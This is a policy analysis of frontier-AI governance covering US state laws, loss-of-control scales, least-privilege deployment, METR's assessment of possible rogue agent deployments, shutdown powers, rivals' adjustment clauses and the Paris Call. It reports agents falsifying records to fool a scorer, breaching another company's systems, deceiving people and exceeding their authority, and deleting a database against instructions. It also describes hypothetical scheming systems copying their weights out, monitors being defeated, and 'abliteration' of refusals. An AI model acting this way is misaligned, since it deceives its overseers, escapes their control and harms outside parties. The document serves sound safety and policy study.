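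### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

As Pistillo points out, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, whereas the AI Act is not explicit about whether it covers such use. The California law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to describe their approach in their published safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. OpenAI therefore had duties under California law in July whether or not it planned to release the model.

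Those duties concern only catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach was far below both thresholds. A regulator could still argue that a model able to take over another company's systems without being told to might do far more damage next time, and that the developer should have assessed this risk.

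The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, and ExploitGym was not designed to provoke that. But METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not amount to deceiving the company. If the incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state.

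New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, which matters when an attack moves from one machine to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. But the agreed starting date was 1 January 2027, so the act did not cover any of the incidents of 2026.

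## Loss of control: limits on permissions, outside assessment and emergency plans

California's and New York's laws largely leave developers to decide what their AI agents can reach and do. Those decisions are deployment controls, and they can help even against an agent that nobody directs, because an agent that cannot reach a circuit breaker cannot open it, whatever its goal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, makes a detailed case for relying on such limits.

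### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ. The EU's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's working database after its user told it to change nothing. The EU definition, read broadly, covers this case, but the report's definition does not, because people regained control easily.

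Stix and colleagues looked for a clearer scale in published scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then divided the scale into three degrees.

| Degree | Harm | Approximate boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited and easy to contain | Less than $1.4 billion in damage | An agent deletes a company's database |
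| Bounded loss of control | Severe, and difficult or very costly to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | AI systems that run power grids cause months of blackouts |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent, and affecting all of humanity | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the middle category and four ended in extinction. For the blackouts, they assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU went unmet for three months, and calculated damage of $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion.

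The scale usefully separates an agent that buys something without asking from one that takes over a power grid. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, which makes the scale less informative than it looks. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of servers and then did nothing might be very hard to remove but cause little financial damage at first. It would rank as a deviation, although it could be a serious warning. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for further research.

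### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues think that tests are too immature to be used to restrict only the models with the abilities and inclinations to escape control. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter, for instance whether a model would have to be able to copy itself. Nobody knows at what level an ability becomes dangerous, or how several moderate abilities might combine.

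Stix and colleagues propose to govern three things outside the model instead. One is the deployment context, meaning the system's task and where it performs it. An AI system that transcribes a military archive carries much less risk than one that helps the military choose targets. They treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

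A system's affordances are the things it can reach, such as the internet, a folder of files or another AI system, and its permissions are what it may do with them. For example, an agent's connection to a social media site is an affordance, and its permissions determine whether it may publish posts or only read them.

The basic rule is to give the system only what its task requires, which security specialists call the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues apply it to an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant does not need the internet, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them. It needs to know when its user is busy, but not why. If it has to attach files, the user can put them in one folder and give it access only to that folder. These limits work the same way whether the danger comes from a simple fault or an unintended aim.

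### An agent at a power company

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Suppose a power company wants an agent to predict demand, schedule repairs and recommend which lines to switch off for maintenance. The stakes are high because a mistake could cut off power to a hospital, and a failure could spread before anyone understood it.

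The company can send the agent weather forecasts and a copy of the sensor readings it needs, so the agent does not need a connection to the internet or the control system. The agent may write a switching plan, which a human operator then checks and carries out. It may not create accounts, widen its own access or delete the record of its actions.

Later the company decides that people react too slowly when demand exceeds supply, and lets the agent disconnect some customers by itself. Equipment that the agent cannot alter limits it to disconnecting 50 megawatts. Stix and colleagues use a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied in a long outage. A 12-hour outage of 50 megawatts would therefore cost $6 million to $9 million. Without the limit, an agent that could disconnect 10,000 megawatts could cause $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion of damage in the same time, which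 is around the boundary for bounded loss of control.

The limit protects the company even if it tested the model poorly, but it covers only that company. If 200 companies use the same agent, each with its own 50-megawatt limit, and a fault makes all the agents disconnect customers at once, the total is again 10,000 megawatts. Stix and colleagues recommend checking for failures that spread between connected systems. A single company can hardly do this for the whole grid, so a regulator or grid operator would have to set a joint limit.

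It is also easy to overlook what an affordance allows, as OpenAI did with the package server that its agents misused.

### Why the limits may not last

Permissions make an agent useful as well as dangerous. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to grant agents more permissions over time, and in more sensitive settings, because each new permission saves money or gives an advantage over a competitor. More capable systems might also persuade people to give them access, or find ways around the limits.

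Stix and colleagues call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system's aims differ from those people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could rule out every malfunction in advance. Stix and colleagues conclude that loss of control would probably follow eventually unless people kept using monitoring, testing and emergency plans to prevent it for as long as such systems were in use.

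Whether a disaster becomes close to inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and better safeguards halve it every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%, however many years pass. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their argument doesn't establish that a disaster is close to inevitable, but it is a good reason to repeat the safety check whenever the model, its task or its access changes.

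### Danger to outsiders before release

In 2025 METR argued that developers and evaluators relied too much on testing models before public release. A powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while its developer is still using it privately, or just storing it. Pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users.

METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights. Employees could secretly misuse the model. An agent with unintended aims could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company, perhaps even during training. If the company stops using the model, employees and agents no longer pose a danger, but thieves can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR pointed out that governments require strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear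 technology, long before they have a product.

METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It also recommended stronger security for model weights, monitoring of internal use, published rules for these decisions and better protection for whistleblowers. It wanted companies to keep their pre-release tests, which help prevent misuse by customers.

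### When AI systems do the research

The most sensitive internal use may be AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), another Apollo report, explains why companies have a strong incentive to automate it. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that can replace some of their work with its best model improves its next model faster, which helps it pull further ahead. It might then prefer to keep its strongest systems to itself, so outsiders would know even less about them.

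The main danger the report describes is a scheming system, one that secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a company gave such a system research work without knowing it was scheming, the system could gain access to more and more resources. The company might even use it in place of the safety researchers who should have caught it. The report also describes the risk that, even without scheming, very rapid progress inside one company could give a few people great power before governments or the public noticed.

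Oversight could also weaken if AI agents produce more work than people can review. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes to its software a day and 100 employees can each review 20, so people check every change. If the agents' output doubles every three months, they will make 32,000 changes a day after a year, and the same employees will be able to check only about 6% of them. The company could have other models review the rest, but its control would then depend on those models not making the same mistakes as the agents.

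Outsiders have little evidence of how close any company is to this point. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low.

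Stix, Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies test AI systems for scheming before using them internally and restrict which employees can use the most capable ones. A dedicated team and a board would supervise internal use. Companies would also tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do and draw up emergency plans with them, perhaps in exchange for energy supplies or help with security. Government involvement is important because a company's board would face the same commercial pressure as the managers it supervises.

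### METR's assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR attempted the outside scrutiny it had called for. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed the risk from each company's internal use as a whole, an assessment it can repeat at regular intervals without waiting for a product launch.

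METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, acting unnoticed and predicting what an opponent would do.

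Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they needed to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks and monitors could read it.

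METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. The July incident fits this assessment fairly well, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated unnoticed for days but could not continue once the company understood what they were doing. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The companies have since built much stronger models, so METR's conclusions about what agents could not do may be out of date. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

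METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also have such information removed, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither central nor solidly defensible, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It did all this partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

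Unlike in some earlier agreements, the companies had no right to approve the final report. That makes its main conclusion more credible, especially since it is unflattering to them. The report's gaps matter more to readers who want to know which company is most at risk, or whether companies outside the group are worse. A company with something to hide can currently decline to take part. Legislators could close the gaps by requiring every large developer to participate and by setting minimum standards for disclosure.

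### Detecting an escape

If a company cannot contain its agents, its deployment controls no longer help much, and governments have to find the agents, stop them and limit the damage. RAND, an American research organisation, examined how ready governments were to do this. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor.

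Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and a set of warning signs, and to keep track of large computing resources. Under their proposal, developers would also set rules for raising the alarm and practise following them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation of people and scheming. These signs could help a company that can read its agents' reasoning, but a government that sees only the resulting cyberattack would have much less evidence.

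*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials in a two-hour crisis meeting. RAND ran it four times with different people. In the first part, participants faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

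The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. The measures they favoured against China, against terrorists and against a rogue AI were incompatible, so a wrong guess could have made the crisis worse. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most such experts work for private companies. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan, which they thought the United States lacked, for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

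Four short exercises cannot show how likely such an attack is or how officials would really behave. The agents had also spread widely by the time participants learned about them, so the scenario skipped the stage at which a response would be easiest. But the lack of a plan and of government experts would also be a problem in a much milder incident.

### Authority to shut a system down

People often suggest cutting an AI system's electricity as a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on computers that the authorities can identify. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court.

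An order to stop an agent might also fail in practice. Officials would first have to find the computers it was using. Data centres have backup power, which kept some running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

Proposals for emergency powers appeared in California and Congress in November 2026. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that none had become law by 23 November and that they left unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and that no US federal plan sets out what happens when a system becomes dangerously capable.

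Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea within days, and the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). That is true of AI as a whole, and a British order would have little force over computers abroad, but the objection is weaker against a power to shut down particular data centres in Britain.

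China has gone further in its written plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that require monitoring and prevention. The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not show that they could stop an escaped system.

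### Help across borders

Escaped agents could use computers in several countries, so one government might find an attack while another had authority over the machines. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that international organisations prepare for this without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover market shocks caused by AI. The United Nations' technology office could write a procedure for cross-border AI incidents. Such procedures would speed up contact between governments, but each would still decide whether to shut down machines on its own territory.

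Some incidents might be impossible to stop quickly even with full cooperation. Gruetzemacher (2026) therefore divides preparation into response (containing and disabling the system) and resilience (keeping society working in the meantime). For a hospital, resilience could mean generators and paper records. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a regular part of life, which would make resilience worth paying for even if none of them became a catastrophe.

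### The view that such scenarios are remote

Some evidence supports the view that loss of control is too remote to plan for. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in the Playbook that the expert consensus in 2025 was that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. All 12 of their concrete scenarios are hypothetical, and they found no real incident that passed their $1.4 billion threshold. METR's finding that agents were poor at acting unnoticed and had not sought lasting power also counts against the more dramatic scenarios.

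Planning also has drawbacks. Officials who prepare for rogue agents have less time to deal with fraud and ordinary cyberattacks. A government could abuse the power to shut down data centres, and a false alarm could interrupt services that millions of people use.

Expert judgement from 2025 is now weak evidence because models have improved so much since then. The July incident also showed that agents can break into another company because they are trying to pass a test, without seeking power. But that breach was far less serious than a disaster on the scale of months of blackouts, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely agents are to cause one.

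Many of the preparations make sense despite this uncertainty. Strict permissions, backup systems and practised emergency procedures also protect against hackers and software faults, so a power company would benefit from them even if no AI system ever escaped. Special shutdown powers are harder to justify this way. A government that wants them should define what evidence justifies an order, limit how long the order lasts and let a court review it promptly.

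## When rivals do not adopt the same safeguards

A power company that limits what its AI agent may do protects its own customers even if other companies set no such limits. A frontier model developer's limits are less effective, because the people it turns away may get the same help from a rival. Some developers therefore explain in their safety frameworks how a rival's weak safeguards could change their own.

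### What the adjustment clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an adjustment clause that applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in the same area, such as cybersecurity. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

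OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A change that led to many smaller attacks could therefore still meet the condition on overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared. According to Constantin, OpenAI has been rewriting the whole framework since August 2026, so the conditions may change.

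*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic widened the conditions under which it could loosen its own restrictions. In 2023 the company allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 it also allowed this if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

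In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to go ahead even if AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If Anthropic justifies this partly by citing the risk from other developers' models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how it affected the decision. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

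Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models, those that could automate AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then do at least as well. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to keep going is greatest. Outside these two situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

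Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff consider rivals' models whenever they decide whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If similar models with few safeguards are already public, staff may conclude that another release adds little risk. The framework has no separate clause on rivals.

| Developer | What a rival's weak safeguards can change | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its own safeguards in the same area | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
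| Anthropic | It may go ahead although the industry-wide risk is high | It must publish its reasoning and sometimes get approval from its board and trust |
| Google | It may judge that a release adds little risk | Staff also weigh the safeguards, the scope of the release and past incidents |

No developer is publicly known to have used such a clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. But a company can take account of its rivals without invoking a clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews, and the duty to announce adjustments covers only formal ones.

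A company can also rewrite its framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. As his question suggests, a company that gives up a promise because of its rivals also gives them a reason to promise less, a drawback that Anthropic's reasoning leaves out.

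### A game with two developers

A small game shows why developers might release models that they would all rather hold back. Suppose developers A and B have each built a model that is good at hacking, and each must decide whether to release it with few safeguards. A release earns 6 points for that developer alone, but the attacks that follow harm both developers by damaging their networks and the public's trust in AI.

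Each developer loses 5 points from the first release. Each loses only 2 more from a second release, because most attackers who want such a model already have one. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, −5 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 point by releasing and nothing by holding back. If B releases, A loses 1 point by releasing too and 5 by holding back. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and lose 1 point each, although both would have preferred that neither release. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

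More generally, let *g* be a developer's gain from its own release, *h*₁ the harm the first release does to each developer, and *h*₂ the added harm from the second. Releasing first benefits a developer if *g* is greater than *h*₁, and releasing second benefits it if *g* is greater than *h*₂. If both release, each is worse off than if neither had when *g* is less than *h*₁ + *h*₂. In the example, *g* is 6, *h*₁ is 5 and *h*₂ is 2, so all three conditions hold.

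A developer gains only 1 point by releasing first but 4 by releasing after a rival has. Once one developer releases, the others therefore give up much more by staying cautious, and an adjustment clause lets a company respond to this change.

With a fine of 2 points for releasing without adequate safeguards, a developer would lose a point by going first, so it will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. But if the rival releases anyway, following still reduces the loss from 5 points to 3. Holding back is better in both cases only if the fine exceeds 4 points. A small fine can therefore keep developers from releasing while they trust each other, but it takes a much larger one to restore restraint after one of them has released.

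The developers want mutual restraint only because they bear enough of the harm themselves. Suppose most of it falls on hospitals and other outsiders, so that the first release lowers each developer's payoff by 2 points and the second lowers it by another 0.5. Each developer then gains 3.5 points when both release, so neither has any reason to seek an agreement. The outsiders would need a government to act for them.

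### When a second release adds more harm than it seems to

The case for adjusting safeguards depends on *h*₂ being small. Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that a company can tell whether it is. The company would have to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own but has weaker safeguards. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and they keep some of their safeguards secret. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to overestimate how capable the rival's model is and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

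A company that drops its safeguards may add risk even when a rival's model is already more dangerous. A criminal might not know about the rival's model, or might find it hard to run, and so benefit when a familiar product drops its filters. Criminals can also combine two models with different strengths. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless product can do about as much damage as the first.

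When the danger is loss of control, a second release may add as much risk as the first. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model. Escaped models might also help each other. The reasoning behind adjustment clauses therefore applies best to misuse by people who already have an equally good alternative.

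Small increases can also accumulate. If ten companies, one after another, each accept a change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each company could honestly call its own contribution small. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because the comparison is still with the developer that has the weakest safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

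### What the game leaves out

A reputation for safety can give a developer a reason to hold back. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff more easily. In the game, a reputation worth more than 1 point would stop a developer from going first, but not from following a rival.

Courts might also reject the argument that a second release made no difference. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the operators of asbestos mines. A worker may have spent time at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A developer that adopts a safeguard and later drops it would also find it hard to claim that it did not foresee the risk.

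Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the game every year, and each holds back until the other releases, then both release every year after that. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 point once and then loses 1 point every year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, breaking the arrangement is worth 1 − *d*/(1 − *d*), which is negative when *d* is more than one half. Restraint can then last without any fine. But a developer has to notice when its rival stops holding back, and outsiders can see a release much more easily than a weakened safeguard or a risky training run.

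Companies sometimes hold back on their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its development in August after finding that Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. This was its first pause for safety reasons, and its framework had committed it to pausing at that level of risk. The pause shows that a written promise can affect what a company does even without an agreement among rivals. Because the pause was short, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a lead.

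### Copying models through their outputs

Through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a rival can catch up with a company without matching its research. The rival's model can gain much of the stronger model's skill, but it does not come with the filters and monitoring that the company runs on its servers.

American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of training models on the answers of American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the three companies through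 IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms.

DeepSeek has disputed part of this. Its researchers said in material published with their September 2025 *Nature* paper that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that text gathered from the web might have contained some. Critics in several countries point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing without asking.

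The accusers hold most of the evidence and have a commercial interest in the outcome. Even if every account belonged to the companies Anthropic named, the number of exchanges would not show how much the exchanges improved those companies' models. Chinese developers also publish original research, and copied answers alone are unlikely to explain how close their models have come to the American ones.

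Deployment controls can address distillation better than most forms of rivalry, because the copier has to use the company's service. But the company cannot recall answers the copier has already collected. ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that abilities also spread through published research and open-weight models, and that no single developer can govern this spread, however responsible it is.

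### What export controls on chips can do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chip controls act earlier than deployment controls because they limit how much computing power a rival has for training and running models. Successive administrations have revised the rules several times, sometimes loosening them. In January 2026, for example, the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, rather than presuming, as before, that it would refuse them.

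Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This suggests a large gap in computing power between the two countries. China has plenty of energy but is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity.

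Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If the computing power of the largest sites tripled every year, a 14-fold gap would take about two years and five months to close. Yet the best Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by months. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies can spread their work over several data centres or rent chips abroad. They can also learn from published research and other companies' models, and make better use of the chips they have.

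The controls probably affect how much AI a country can use more than whether it can build one strong model. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and keep fewer agents working at once. This helps limit dangers such as millions of automated attacks or AI systems speeding up AI research. It gives little protection against a danger that needs only a few copies of a model, as the $42 cost of a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

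Chip controls don't make a rival more careful. They can't remove chips a company already has or make it install filters, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Their main value for safety is that they may give American developers a longer lead, which helps only if the developers use some of that time to build safeguards.

### Does caution hand the lead to a rival?

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. People make a similar argument about countries, with China as the rival that would take over.

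How much of its lead a country gives up depends on the safeguard. OpenAI's two-week pause would use up about 7% of the seven-month lead over Chinese developers that IAPS estimated. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20% to its computing needs. If computing power triples every year, that amounts to a one-time delay of two months. Together the two measures would use up about a third of the lead. This is a rough upper estimate, because much of the monitoring covers the use of models and need not slow training by the same amount. The estimate suggests that fear of China is a poor reason to skip filters and monitoring, but a better reason to avoid a long pause that nobody else joins.

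Others think the race is the larger danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as models improve. They could range from a flawed consumer product that annoys its users to a catastrophic security failure in a stronger system.

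Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She sees the danger in a long period before AGI when governments do not know what their rivals can do and may misjudge them, and she argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Her argument depends on openness as much as speed, and the volume's editors ask whether competitors under pressure would be open with each other. The companies' conduct suggests that they often would not. OpenAI's agents had misused its systems for two months before the public heard of the July breach.

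The belief that the winner of the race would dominate the world also makes caution look riskier than it may be. James Fearon argues that AGI would probably not let a country destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the attack would be too complex, it could not be rehearsed, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, a country that came second could still deter an invasion. But Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a country that wrongly fears a rival is about to win could still attack.

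### What China's government and scientists say

Arguments for racing often assume that China would not show restraint. Officially, China supports controls on AI but opposes American restrictions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control. It also objected to forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI development, and to disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers the American chip controls.

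After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other leading Chinese scientists joined Yoshua Bengio and several Western colleagues in proposing limits that no AI system should cross. One limit was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Chinese developers' record on safety is mixed. Shanghai AI Lab is one of the 13 organisations that Williams and colleagues list as having published a safety framework by October 2025. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in the British tests. This record does not support the claim that Chinese developers ignore safety, but an American company could not safely assume that they will match its safeguards.

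American developers have begun to look for a way out of the dilemma. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their interests. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* points out that getting all frontier developers to agree on a common pace would be hard. In the two-player game, if one developer stays outside the agreement, the other will release.

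## International agreements: the Paris Call and what binding rules would need

A pact among AI companies is fragile if one company stays out, but a government can bind every developer in its territory, and governments can agree on common rules. On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video to discuss the risks of frontier models. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of shared promises without legal force.

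### Who signed the Paris Call

The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

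*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not listed among the signatories either. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, so the government with the most power over them has made no commitment under the Call.

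### What the signers promised

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Under these conditions, a company that already lets outsiders test its models can keep the promise without changing anything, while any other company can argue that testing would be inappropriate.

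In a stricter passage, all signers commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life and with credible independent evaluation. This commitment could become important as governments write such standards, but it adds little where they have none.

Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although a way to shut them down would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Signers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, but did not say what they would do about it.

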